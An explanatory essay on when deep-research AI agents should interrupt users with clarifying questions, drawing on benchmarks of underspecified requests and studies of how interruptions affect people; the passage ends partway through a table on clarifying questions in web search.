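# When a deep-research agent should interrupt its user to ask for preferences

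## What does a deep-research agent need to know that only the user can tell it?

A deep-research agent is an AI system that takes a request, plans the research, searches over many steps and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI and Google both offer one, and research groups have released open versions. A run, from the request to the finished report, can take anything from minutes to hours. The user typically writes a sentence or two at the start and reads the report at the end. In between, the agent makes many choices, including some that the user would have had a view on.

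Requests are often underspecified, meaning that they leave out information the agent needs to produce what the user wants. Some of this is due to haste, but Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, point to a cause that is harder to fix. People bring these agents questions they can't easily answer themselves, so they may not yet know quite what they need, or may lack the words to describe it. The agent can ask a clarifying question to settle what the request leaves open, but this interrupts the user by demanding their attention. Asking is one form of preference elicitation, which means finding out what a user wants. The other form is observing what the user chooses. A question is worth the interruption only if the user knows the answer, so it helps to start with what users know and agents don't.

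### The choices inside a run

*Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides a run into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. In this account, the agent breaks the request into an ordered list of subgoals, then writes search queries for each one using the plan and any evidence it has collected so far. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) includes query writing in planning and splits web exploration into searching and synthesis, because fetching the wrong page and believing the wrong page are different failures. Its four stages (planning, searching, synthesis, report) also suit a discussion of preferences, since a user may care both about what the agent reads and about what it gives weight to.

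Suppose a user types "a report on home batteries". The user may want to buy a battery for the garage or invest in the companies that make them, and the agent can't tell which from the request.

The research plan depends almost entirely on why the user wants the report. A buyer needs to know how much storage a household uses, what installation costs and whether the purchase would pay off at the local electricity tariff. An investor needs market shares, margins and the likely course of subsidies. The agent also needs to know the scope (which countries, which years, whether an electric car that can power a house counts) and the depth, because a five-page report needs fewer subgoals than a fifty-page one.

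While searching, which an agent may do tens or hundreds of times in one run, it needs to know which sources the user trusts. A buyer might want independent tests and distrust manufacturers' pages as advertising, while an investor might want company filings and ignore consumer reviews. When the agent synthesizes its findings, it faces trade-offs that the evidence can't resolve. If one battery is cheap with a short warranty and another is expensive with a long one, the recommendation to a buyer depends on how they weigh price against durability. For an investor, the long warranty is partly a liability for the company that offers it. When the agent writes the report, it needs to know the audience and format, such as a page of advice with a comparison table or a memo for an investment committee.

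An early mismatch over scope, emphasis, audience or time horizon carries through planning, search and synthesis, as Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *IDRBench*, a benchmark for research agents that can ask a user questions. In their setup, the agent can ask questions to frame the task before planning, to adjust direction as evidence comes in, and to settle emphasis before writing. They accept that one open-ended request can support several reasonable reports, and each of their tasks treats one of these as the target. Even a more capable agent couldn't tell from the request alone which report the user wants, because the request doesn't contain that information.

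*IntentRL* (2026) gives an example similar to the batteries one: "give me a report about deep research agents". The user might want technical details, such as memory and base models, or applications in finance or health care. An agent that doesn't ask tends to follow its own implicit biases and may, for instance, build the whole report around ReAct, a well-known method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

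### What more searching can settle

Much of what an agent doesn't know at the start of a run doesn't need to come from the user. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates user-side information, such as an unstated preference or intent, from world-side information, such as the attributes of a product or the terms of a policy. The agent can therefore act on what it has, clarify with the user, or verify in the world. For example, the price of a particular battery is world-side information, while whether the user owns or rents the house is user-side.

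An agent can better decide whether to search or ask by considering who holds the information, since users hold facts as well as preferences. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) instead has a model retrieve documents when the answer is definite and objective, and ask when it is the user's subjective choice. This rule handles most cases, but it would send an agent to search for a household's yearly electricity consumption, a buyer's budget, or the shares an investor already owns. These are all definite and objective, but a web search won't find them.

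A second test is whether the user cares how a gap is filled. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option or most likely has a specific, unstated intent. A user would accept either of two equally good price databases, but not a report written for investors if they are a buyer. Because the agent answers on the user's behalf, the test is only as reliable as the model's assumptions about what people usually want.

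Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, turn the distinction into a matter of degree. They took complete instructions for long agent tasks and removed pieces of information from them. To choose the pieces, they had a language model rate each one for criticality (how badly the task goes if the agent uses a wrong value) and for guessability (whether the agent could recover the value on its own), each at 0, 0.5 or 1. Then

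priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

A required output filename that nobody could guess scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An equally critical input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. An obvious default scores 0, no matter how important it is. A research agent can search the web instead of a folder, so published facts are guessable in this sense. The user's purpose mostly isn't, unless the agent has a record of earlier conversations. Because a model estimated these ratings, Pu and colleagues then ran agents on the shortened tasks to see which omissions made the results worse.

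To fill some gaps, the agent has to both search and ask the user. For example, a user may not know the trade's word for the kind of battery they have in mind. The agent can find candidate terms by searching, but only the user can confirm which one fits. Wen and colleagues conclude that research agents should learn to distinguish uncertainty that further search can resolve from information that has to come from the user.

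### Two ways to sort what is missing

Researchers who study agents on workplace and coding tasks mostly use the classification from LHAW. Pu and colleagues arrived at it by looking at what information, when absent, made agents fail or diverge across 33 simulated office tasks. It has four dimensions:

- Goal: what the agent should produce, and what counts as finished.
- Input: which data, file, system or tool it should work from.
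- Constraint: the thresholds, time ranges, methods and other rules it should follow.
- Context: the background knowledge, jargon or house conventions it needs to read the request correctly.

These dimensions can overlap. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same four, describes an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it emerges that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. That detail could count as a constraint, because it sets a time period, or as context, because it is a company convention.

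Wen and colleagues started from research requests instead. They drew three categories from the logs of junior researchers who reworded their questions until a research agent gave a satisfactory answer. Scope is the boundary of the question in time, place, population or domain. Terminology is the precise technical term or named thing. Preference is what the user expects of the answer, such as evaluation criteria, comparisons or format. This sense of "preference" is narrower than the one in "preference elicitation", which would also include wanting a report on Spain alone.

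The table classifies the gaps in the battery request under both schemes. The classifications follow the finer subdivisions that Pu and colleagues list and the instructions that Wen and colleagues wrote for removing each kind of information, though a few are judgement calls.

| Missing from "a report on home batteries" | Agent-task classification | Research-log classification |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer or investor | Goal | No clear place |
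| Country and years | Constraint | Scope |
| The exact type of battery | Context | Terminology |
| Criteria for ranking the options | Constraint, sometimes goal | Preference |
| Length, audience, format | Goal | Preference |
| Which sources to trust | Input | Preference, at a stretch |

So scope falls mostly under constraint, terminology under context, and preference under both goal and constraint. Input has no close counterpart in the research logs, perhaps because a research agent finds its own material, while a workplace agent has to be told which file to open. The purpose behind the request matters most in the battery example, but the research-log scheme has no category for it and the other scheme has only a rough one.

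The two groups differ more in what they count as a problem. Pu and colleagues distinguish semantic ambiguity, where a request has several valid readings and each leads to a complete answer, from underspecification in a strict sense, where the agent cannot succeed without the missing information. They study only underspecification, and they discard any shortened task that becomes a different but valid one, as when "find me all users between the age of 18-34" loses its age range. That filter suits their purpose, but research agents ordinarily face the kind of case it discards. A question about battery subsidies, for example, is still answerable if the user leaves out the country. Wen and colleagues warn that an agent may then give a well-cited answer to a broader or different question than the user intended, usually with no signal that anything was missing. Here, "underspecified" has to cover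 both tasks that fail without the missing information and tasks that become different but valid ones, and findings from workplace tasks apply to research agents only by analogy.

### What the agent can do about a gap

When an agent needs information that search won't provide, it can ask the user, "Do you want to buy a battery, or invest in the companies that make them?" It can also tell the user what it is assuming, such as that they are a homeowner looking to buy, and proceed. The user can then correct a wrong assumption, but if it first appears in the finished report, the agent will have already done the research based on it.

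Or the agent can infer the missing detail silently. In one case that Wen and colleagues print, they deleted the severity from a question about how the drug methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema. The agent's answer discussed moderate and severe disease anyway, and it kept full marks against the original question. Silent inference can succeed like this when the agent's material already leans towards what the user meant. But a reader can't tell a good inference from a failure to notice the gap. Wen and colleagues don't try to distinguish them either, and label a run "unaware" whenever the agent shows no sign of having recognised that something was missing.

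The last option is to cover several readings of the question. Another of their questions asked how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches microscopic worms. When the species name was replaced with "a fungus", the agent discussed worm-trapping fungi in general and then structures in the fruiting bodies of a quite different group. Its score for covering what the original question required fell from 0.75 to 0.25. One case proves little, but covering several readings leaves less space for each, as when a report splits its pages evenly between battery buyers and investors.

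### Five roles for the user

Not every agent has all four options, because its designers decide how much to involve the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It treats autonomy as a choice separate from capability, so even a strong agent can check with its user at every step. The paper describes five levels, each named for the user's role, and illustrates them all with one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, keeping the same model, tools and computer throughout.

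At the lowest level, the user is an operator who plans the work and asks the agent for help, such as suggesting a query or summarizing a page. A user who is a collaborator plans with the agent, divides the tasks with it, and can edit its output or take over.

When the user acts as a consultant, the agent leads the planning and execution and asks the user for expertise, preferences and direction. In the essay's example, the agent drafts a plan that starts with a broad literature review and ends with retrieving data. The user doesn't want quantitative analysis until they have seen the research questions, so the agent drops the data retrieval. As it works, it asks the user which areas of the literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable. The user can comment on a running document of findings, pause the agent or have it redo a step, but cannot take direct control of the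 work.

Most of the difficulty about interrupting arises when the user is a consultant, who is available but busy with something else. An operator is already present, and an observer is out of reach. Feng, McDonald and Zhang say that an agent with a consultant needs some knowledge of what expertise and preferences the user can best contribute, and that when it consults the user may affect the kind and quality of feedback it gets. They suggest that agent and user may need a training period together. They leave three questions open: when the agent should consult, how it can get high-quality feedback, and how it should incorporate that feedback, particularly when one requested change leads to many others. In the battery example, if the user reveals halfway through that they are an investor, the agent has to revise other parts of the report as well as add a chapter.

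The agent contacts an approver only when it hits a problem it cannot resolve, or needs credentials or approval for a consequential action. It still displays its plan but does not ask for comments. When choosing the report's format, an agent may ask a consultant what they want from the report, but with an approver it picks a format and asks for confirmation. An observer can only read the activity log and switch the agent off, so an agent built for an observer cannot ask anything.

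### Preference and permission

A request for sign-off looks like a clarifying question on the screen, and an agent with a consultant will send both, since it too sometimes needs passwords. The agent asks a clarifying question, such as "Do you want prices for Germany or for all of Europe?", to learn what would make a good report. It asks for sign-off, as in "May I send your address to three installers to get quotes?", to get permission to do something with effects outside the report, and it may learn nothing from the answer about what the report should contain.

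The difference matters most when the user doesn't answer. If the user ignores the question about Germany, the agent can pick a reading, state its choice and continue, and the worst likely result is a report that misses the point. If the user ignores the question about the address, the agent has no permission and should not contact the installers, however confident it is that the user would have agreed. A separate risk with permission requests, which worries Feng, McDonald and Zhang, is that disengaged users will approve them without consideration. A design that asks fewer questions to spare the user's attention therefore has to treat the two kinds separately.

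## What does a report lose when the agent guesses, and gain when it asks?

An agent that guesses wrong about what its user wants can still write an accurate, well-cited report, but it will suit a different reader. Fact-checking won't reveal this loss, so researchers measure it by removing details from a complete request and seeing how much worse the report gets, or by letting the agent ask for missing details and seeing how much the report improves.

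### What three researchers left out

Wen and colleagues drew their categories of scope, terminology and preference from the logs of three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science. For two weeks, the researchers asked DR Tulu, an open research agent, questions from their own work and reworded any that it answered poorly. DR Tulu couldn't hold a conversation, so each reworded question was a complete request that started a new run.

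The researchers shared the conversations in which the first attempt had failed, which gave 203 pairs of first and final requests. In 176 pairs, the final request added information missing from the first. Of those 176, 45% added scope, 37% terminology and 33% preferences, and about a fifth added more than one kind.

The pairs show what people add when their first request isn't good enough, but they can't show how often that happens because they leave out every question that DR Tulu answered well the first time. An agent might not have got all of these details by asking at the start, since a researcher may have learned the right technical term from the first, unsatisfactory report.

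### Well-cited reports that miss the point

To measure the damage, Wen and colleagues took complete questions from three benchmarks of open-ended research and had a language model remove the same kinds of information. The model deleted the scope, deleted the preferences, or replaced technical terms with vague ones, first making one kind of change at a time and then all of them together. The team checked the rewritten requests by hand and had a second model try to tell them apart from the first requests that the three researchers had typed. The second model was right 58% of the time in one round and 54% in another, where guessing would give 50%, so the rewritten requests looked fairly natural.

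Three agents then wrote a report for each version of every question: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with the same search tools as DR Tulu. A judge model scored every report against a rubric, a list of what a good answer to the complete question should contain, even when the agent had seen only the shortened version. The score therefore measures how much of the original need the report met.

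One question was about inhaling tranexamic acid, a drug that slows bleeding, to treat bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the surgery was deleted from the question, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood or bleed in the lungs, and its rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Average scores fell when details were deleted from questions, though some reports scored about as well and a few scored higher.

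Three agents and three benchmarks gave nine comparisons for each kind of missing information. Removing scope lowered the score significantly in seven, and so did blurring the terminology. Removing preferences did so in only four, usually by less. Removing everything lowered the score in all nine, by 26% to 65%.

Wen and colleagues observe that agents with higher scores on complete questions generally lost more points on incomplete ones, and suggest that agents trained specifically for research depend more on a full request. But on the ResearchQA benchmark, all three agents lost between 60% and 65% of their original score, so the better agents may have lost more points there only because they started with higher scores.

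Citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims attached to them, held up much better. With everything removed, it went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. Tongyi DeepResearch doesn't give explicit citations, so its precision couldn't be tested. These figures cover only claims with a citation, and about half of DR Tulu's citations failed even on the complete questions. But there is no sign in them that a vague request makes an agent invent more. A user who spot-checks the sources of a misdirected report will find them about as sound as usual.

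The search logs suggest how the reports went astray. When the request lacked details, the agents took fewer search words from it and used more that appeared neither in the request nor in anything they had found so far. These words presumably came from the model's training. When all the details were removed, the agents also jumped between aspects of the topic more often, narrowed their searches less often and fetched more new documents, but they didn't pick up more search terms from those documents. The extra searching covered more of the subject without bringing the agents back to what the user meant, as one would expect if the missing information was never on the web.

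### Why stated assumptions look harmful

The agents in this experiment could reply with a question but rarely did, and nothing in their instructions suggested that a request might be incomplete. Even on requests with everything removed, the agent showed no sign of noticing a gap in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and the benchmark. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch asked a question in at most 2% of these runs, and GPT-5.4 in 13% to 18%. No user was there to answer, so a run that ended in a question produced no report. If the judge scored those runs anyway, the missing reports account for part of GPT-5.4's measured loss.

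When the agents did notice a gap, they more often stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions (scope, terminology, preferences and everything together), these runs lost more of their score than the runs in which the agent noticed nothing. The agents chose when to state an assumption, and they were probably more likely to notice a gap when it was serious, so this difference doesn't show that stating assumptions makes reports worse.

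An invented example shows how this could mislead. Suppose a report with a mild gap loses 5 points if the agent says nothing and 4 if it states its assumption, while a report with a severe gap loses 30 and 25. Agents say nothing in 100 runs, of which 90 have mild gaps and 10 have severe ones, and state their assumptions in 10 runs, of which 2 have mild gaps and 8 have severe ones. The silent runs lose 7.5 points on average and the others lose 20.8, even though stating the assumption is better for both kinds of gap.

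Wen and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The gaps an agent overlooks may be mild enough for it to infer a plausible reading, while those it notices may reflect real doubt about what the user wants. The mix of tasks also differed between runs with and without a stated assumption. DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51% of its runs on the fully stripped requests from one benchmark, and in 13% on those from another.

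A fair test would give the same agent the same incomplete request twice and tell it to state its assumptions in only one of the runs. But this would not measure the main benefit of stating them, which is that a user can correct them before the agent does the research.

### Questions with one right answer

The value of asking is easiest to measure when a task has a single correct answer. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 such questions for search agents, which look for a fact instead of writing a report. Each question describes something obscure using only the features it shares with something famous. One describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a fast projectile while the other side tries to intercept it. The answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport in which the defenders block a plastic puck with wooden boards, but the description also fits baseball.

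The agent could search the web, ask the user a yes-or-no question, or answer. A language model simulated the user. It had a hidden list of the distinguishing features and could reply "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

GPT-5 did best of the 17 models, all from 2024 and 2025. Its accuracy depended heavily on what it could do:

| What GPT-5 had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Neither search nor questions | 7.6% |
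| Search only | 9.5% |
| Search and questions | 13.7% |
| Questions only | 25.2% |
| The hidden features, without having to ask | 67.9% |

Search alone barely helped, as expected from how Deng and colleagues built the test questions. More oddly, GPT-5 did worse when it could both search and ask the user than when it could only ask, and none of the eight models tested both ways did better. The most likely reason is that searching replaced asking. GPT-5 spent less than a third of its turns asking questions when it could do both.

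Deng and colleagues then took 50 of the questions and required the models to ask a minimum number of times before answering. GPT-5's accuracy doubled from 20% to 40% when it had to ask at least eight questions. Its accuracy was still 20% when it averaged about six, though with only 50 test questions, a few answers make a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 8% to at most 18%, and GPT-4o-mini scored below its best unforced result at every required minimum. When there was no minimum, GPT-4o-mini asked more than twice as many questions as GPT-5, but Deng and colleagues rated only 22% of them useful, compared with 38% of GPT-5's.

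These results show that asking the user can supply information that search can't, but they give little evidence of how often that happens in ordinary use. This is because the researchers chose pairs in which the famous thing would draw the agent away from the right answer, and they revised any question that two of three test models could answer without asking. Commercial research agents did no better on this set, with OpenAI's Deep Research getting 6.7% right and Doubao's Deep Search 10.0%.

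Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested newer models on longer searches. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese. Each question is a chain of steps, and they made one, two or three of the steps ambiguous. In one chain, the first step is to identify a game by the studio Pathea that "won an award", but two games fit. An agent that picks the wrong one then looks up its publisher and that publisher's other games without finding any sign of the mistake.

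Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 81.0% of questions correctly when the steps were clear and 40.8% when they were blurred, even though it could ask for help. The agents already had instructions to ask when search couldn't settle the answer. Adding an explicit reminder that questions might be ambiguous raised Gemini's score to 53.1%, recovering less than a third of the loss. Across ten models, the reminder raised average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 completed more steps with the reminder but got slightly fewer final answers right.

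Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did at 146 blurred steps that nine models all reached. Agents that searched and then asked got past the step 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed after three searches or fewer and 51.9% for those that guessed after more searches. Tao and colleagues interpret the last figure to mean that agents noticed several candidates and kept searching when they should have asked.

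They may be right, but the agents again chose what to do, and agents probably search more on hard steps. This doubt is weaker for the benefit of asking, because that gap is much larger. However, 93.4% is close to the best that asking could achieve, because the simulated user always had a clue, written in advance to settle that exact step, and gave it to any agent that asked about the right thing. A real person trying to remember a game might not know which award it won.

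### Reports written with and without questions

A research report has no single right answer, so in IDRBench, Feng and colleagues used existing reports as targets. They took 100 requests, half in Chinese and half in English, from a benchmark that pairs each request with a report, and shortened the requests by 10% to 90%. One original request was for study notes on the Diamond Sutra, a Buddhist text, with its relevance to daily life, work, business, marriage, parenting, emotional well-being and dealing with other people. The shortened version mentioned only "various aspects of life".

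Each of seven models ran every task twice, once alone and once with the option of questioning a simulated user. It could do so once before planning, up to three times during the research and once before writing the report, with one or two questions each time. All of these turns were optional. The simulated user could see the target report and kept each answer under 50 words.

Feng and colleagues measured success with an alignment score out of 100, which averages five measures of how close a report comes to the target report. One measure compares the two reports as a whole. Three count the sentences, paragraphs and longer passages that have a close match in the other report. For the fifth, a model lists 8 to 20 topics from the original, detailed request and scores how well the new report covers them relative to the target.

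Asking raised the alignment score by 6.39 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.09 to 7.82. All seven models improved on all five measures. Of the 700 pairs of runs, the report written after asking questions scored higher in 74.4% and lower in 19.9%. In the remaining pairs, the two scores were within half a point of each other.

The average is more informative than this split. An agent that runs the same task twice will write two different reports even if it asks nothing, so some pairs would have landed in the "improved" and "worsened" columns by chance. The confidence interval doesn't capture this variation, because it reflects only which tasks were sampled. Some reports probably did get worse because the agent asked a poor question or overreacted to the answer, but how many can't be known without repeated runs.

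The table lists the models by how often they asked.

| Model | Score alone | Score with questions | Gain | Turns used, of 5 | API cost per report, alone and with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 54.81 | 65.78 | 10.96 | 4.62 | $0.02, $0.03 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73.45 | 79.89 | 6.43 | 3.41 | $0.39, $0.75 |
| Qwen3-235B | 63.96 | 69.67 | 5.71 | 3.10 | $0.14, $0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.35 | 78.64 | 5.29 | 2.70 | $0.15, $0.19 |
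| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 75.51 | 80.47 | 4.96 | 1.93 | $0.99, $2.22 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.59 | 78.97 | 3.37 | 1.32 | $0.47, $0.59 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 67.55 | 75.52 | 7.97 | 1.08 | $0.19, $0.28 |

Feng and colleagues point out that the gains don't follow the number of turns, but the only exception is Grok, which gained almost 8 points from barely one turn per report. Its result shows that one well-used turn can raise the score more than three turns do. Among the other six models, the more a model asked, the more it gained. This doesn't prove that asking more caused the larger gains. Llama asked the most and gained the most, but it also started with the lowest score and so had the most room to improve. Seven models are too few to separate the two explanations.

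Asking usually added little to the cost of a report. For four of the models, the cost of model calls rose by 12 cents or less per report, although it nearly doubled for Gemini and more than doubled for Claude. Qwen's reports became slightly cheaper. Part of any change reflects the different research that followed the answers.

As a check on the simulated user, two people answered Gemini's questions on ten of the tasks. The average score was 71.25 when Gemini worked alone, 76.76 with the people's answers and 78.42 with the simulated user's. The people's answers raised the score about three quarters as much as the simulated user's did, though with ten tasks and two people that fraction could easily have come out differently. The score measured closeness to the target report, not to any report the two people might have wanted for themselves. The check therefore shows that an agent can use people's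 answers, but not whether people who wanted a report would have been happier with the result.

### Do preferences matter less than scope?

Findings about preferences seem to conflict. Wen and colleagues found that removing preferences from a request did little harm. In IDRBench, however, agents benefited from the simulated user's answers, and a model classified 98% of those answers as clarifying preferences.

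Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a preference. IDRBench counts scope, audience, format, priorities and constraints as preferences. Wen and colleagues call much of that scope, which they found matters a good deal.

The rest comes from what each score can measure. Two people might both type "compare home batteries sold in Germany" without mentioning that one cares most about price and the other about durability. A rubric written from this request would be the same for both, so a report that recommends the cheapest battery would get the same score for either reader. Deleting preferences from the request would make no difference either, because it doesn't contain any.

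Wen and colleagues could therefore test only preferences written into benchmark questions, such as a request for a detailed comparison of strengths and weaknesses. Only 150 of nearly 900 questions contained one. In ResearchQA, only 27 of 500 did, so few that the test could miss a moderate loss. They found that an agent can usually cover the expected content without being told these preferences, but this doesn't show that an agent doesn't need to know what its reader cares about.

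IDRBench comes closer to measuring how well a report fits one person, because each target report reflects choices that the shortened request left out and the simulated user can reveal. But similarity to the target still isn't quite the same as fit to a person, because no particular person had asked for that report.

The three junior researchers are the only people in these studies who judged reports they wanted for their own work. They added preferences in 33% of their rewordings, almost as often as they added terminology, and each time they had to wait for another run. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that preferences mattered more to them than the rubric scores imply.

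Wen and colleagues advise users to put scope and precise terms first when they write a request. That seems sensible for users, but an agent doesn't necessarily need to ask about them first. Someone who doesn't know the technical term for a kind of battery can't supply it when asked, but can usually say whether price matters more than durability.

### What a simulated user can show

No real user would answer questions for 700 reports, so these experiments need simulated users, who also make comparisons between models fairer by treating every agent alike. If an agent with a simulated user does no better than one working alone, it is probably asking the wrong questions or failing to use the answers. Improvement is harder to interpret. In all three benchmarks the simulated user has part of the answer key, and in IDRBench all of it, so almost any relevant reply will bring the report closer to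 the key.

Feng and colleagues checked that their simulated user wasn't dictating the report. Of 1,816 replies, a model flagged 38 for giving away content that belonged in the report, such as a specific conclusion or figure. In the English tasks, the longest run of words a reply shared with the target averaged under five words. When the simulated user had only a summary with 10% to 20% of the target's detail, the alignment scores hardly changed.

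Copying, then, can't explain much of the gain, but steering by the simulated user might. The simulated user was told to guide the agent towards a report "as similar as possible to the expected report", and to redirect it to the main focus if it asked about something minor. So an agent that asks about price might hear that price doesn't matter much and that it should compare how well each approach scales. A real user might just answer the question. This probably makes the gains look larger than they would be with real users, and it makes agents that ask careless questions look better than they are.

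Deng and colleagues compared their simulated user with people more directly. Two people read the hidden features and answered 100 of the agents' questions. Their answers agreed fairly well with the model's, with kappa values of 0.76 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This confirms that the model reads a list of features roughly as a person would, but not that a person trying to describe a half-remembered sport would have such a list in mind.

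Simulated users can also understate the value of asking. When Deng and colleagues let their simulated users reply in full sentences instead of "yes" or "no", GPT-5's accuracy rose from 13.7% to 25.7%. A real person might also volunteer something the agent hadn't thought to ask about. People change their minds as they learn more, too. A homeowner who wants to buy a battery might learn halfway through the research that it would take twenty years to pay for itself, and ask about solar panels instead. A simulated user with a fixed target would keep steering towards batteries, and an agent that switched to solar panels would lose points.

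A higher alignment score doesn't guarantee a better report in other ways, either, because IDRBench doesn't directly assess whether the facts are accurate, the citations reliable or the sources good. In a stronger test, people would bring their own requests, an agent would handle each request twice, once asking the user questions and once not, and each person would choose between the two reports without knowing which was which.

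Even that would leave out the user's effort in answering. A simulated user replies at once and has nothing else to do. In IDRBench, Llama's four or five rounds of questions added half a cent to the cost of each report, but a person who had to return to the screen each time would count the interruptions too.

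## What does an interruption cost the user?

Asking questions usually adds little to the computing a report requires, so the larger burden is probably on the user's time and attention. The user has to notice the question, recall what they asked for and why, work out an answer, and find their place again in what they were doing. If they are away and the agent waits for a reply, the report is also late.

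Suppose an agent asks a battery buyer, "Should the battery keep the house running in a power cut?" It could ask as soon as the buyer sends the request, or twenty minutes into the run, when the buyer is writing an email in another window and won't look at the agent again for 40 minutes. These invented figures show how the cost might differ:

| Part of the cost | Just before the run | Twenty minutes in |
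|---|---|---|
| Noticing the question | 0 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Recalling the request | 0 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Working out an answer | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Returning to other work | 0 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Total attention | 15 seconds | 1 minute 50 seconds |
| Delay to the report, if the agent waits | 15 seconds | About 40 minutes |

Answering takes the same effort both times, but the early question takes less attention because the buyer is still looking at the screen, remembers the request and hasn't started anything else. Bailey and Konstan (2006) expected an interruption to disrupt people less between two tasks, after they have released mental resources from one and before they commit them to the next. A late question may also take longer to answer than the table allows, because the agent will have read things that the buyer hasn't. "Do you have a three-phase supply?" makes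 little sense until the agent explains that several of the cheaper batteries need one.

However, even an early question can delay the report. Someone who sends a request and goes straight to lunch will come back to a question instead of a report, and the agent will still have the whole run to do. The agent can avoid this delay by guessing the answer and carrying on while it waits, but it may then have to redo some of the work.

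### Interrupting people at their own work

Experiments on interruption mostly predate AI agents, but they measured costs that simulated users can't show. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, tested whether the timing of an interruption matters. They had 25 people watch recordings of three computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. They then used the boundaries most people agreed on to predict good and bad moments to interrupt.

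Sixteen people corrected documents, summarised video clips and looked up publications. In most trials, they also had to choose a title for a news story in a full-screen pop-up. For example, a well-timed pop-up appeared after they had written a summary but before they saved it, and a badly timed one appeared while the video was playing.

On scales from 0 to 5, participants rated their annoyance 56% higher at the bad moments than at the good ones, their frustration 49% higher and their time pressure 55% higher. They also rated the software as 43% more respectful of their task when the pop-ups came at good moments. Well-timed pop-ups were not significantly more annoying than no pop-up, though a study of 16 people could easily miss a small difference. The effect of timing did not differ significantly between the three tasks, although one was an extreme case in which the pop-up hid a video as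 it played.

Timing had no measurable effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly people got back to them. This may be because the software recorded events only to the nearest second, but an interruption can also burden people without slowing them down. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people play a human resources manager and each answer three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" contacted them every two minutes by phone or instant message, with questions either about human resources or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to buy for 240 employees.

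Not counting the time spent on the interruptions, participants took 22.8 minutes without them and 20.3 to 20.6 minutes with them. They made no more errors, but their emails were slightly shorter. They also felt worse, as their ratings on a 20-point scale show:

| Rating | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
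| Time pressure | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose to interruptions, and that this puts them under more strain. Questions about the task were no less stressful than unrelated ones.

Other studies disagree about which of these effects appears. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) found that interruptions made tasks take longer but did not affect stress, pressure or flow. Powers (2019), in *Examining the Effects of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, attributes conflicting results partly to differences in when the interruption comes. The safest reading is that interruptions can slow users down or strain them, so a designer who measures only one effect may miss the other.

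### When the user has delegated the work

After giving a research agent a task, the user usually works on something else. The agent's question interrupts that work as the supervisor's did, so the strain that Mark and colleagues measured could carry over. Good timing could also help, but it is harder to achieve. An agent can wait to ask until it has finished a plan or a round of searching, but the user may not be at a break in their own work then. Unless the agent can monitor what the user is doing, it can't detect whether they have just sent an email or are halfway through a sentence.

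The size of these effects probably doesn't apply to research agents. Participants in both experiments had to respond at once, and Mark and colleagues interrupted theirs every two minutes. A research agent might ask two or three questions in an hour, and the user can usually finish a sentence before replying. The agent's questions also help the user get something they want, unlike the news stories and hot dogs.

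But these experiments also left out two ways an interruption can burden a user who has delegated work. A question about a report makes the user recall what they asked for and what they already know, whereas participants could answer the hot dog question without remembering anything. The participants also weren't waiting for a result, so a delay didn't hold them up.

More recently, 30 participants interviewed for *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) said that an AI assistant's unprompted offers of help generally didn't disrupt them. Their case was easier than that of a deep-research user, though, because the assistant offered help with questions they were already working on. They could also decline the help, and they didn't have to return to a task they had handed over.

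### Good and poor questions in search

How much a question bothers people also depends on whether it helps. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2023) had 89 people search the web in 241 sessions. Some used an ordinary search page, and others saw clarifying questions above the results. The researchers had written these questions in advance and sorted them by quality. For someone planning a holiday in Bellevue, Washington, a good question was which Bellevue they meant, with several listed, and a poor one was what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

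| Questions in the session | Satisfaction, out of 5 | Positive about helpfulness | Correct results saved | Length of session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 1.86 | 67 seconds |
| Poor ones only | 3.00 | 22% | 2.17 | 69 seconds |
| Middling ones only | 3.63 | 50% | 1.58 | 56 seconds |
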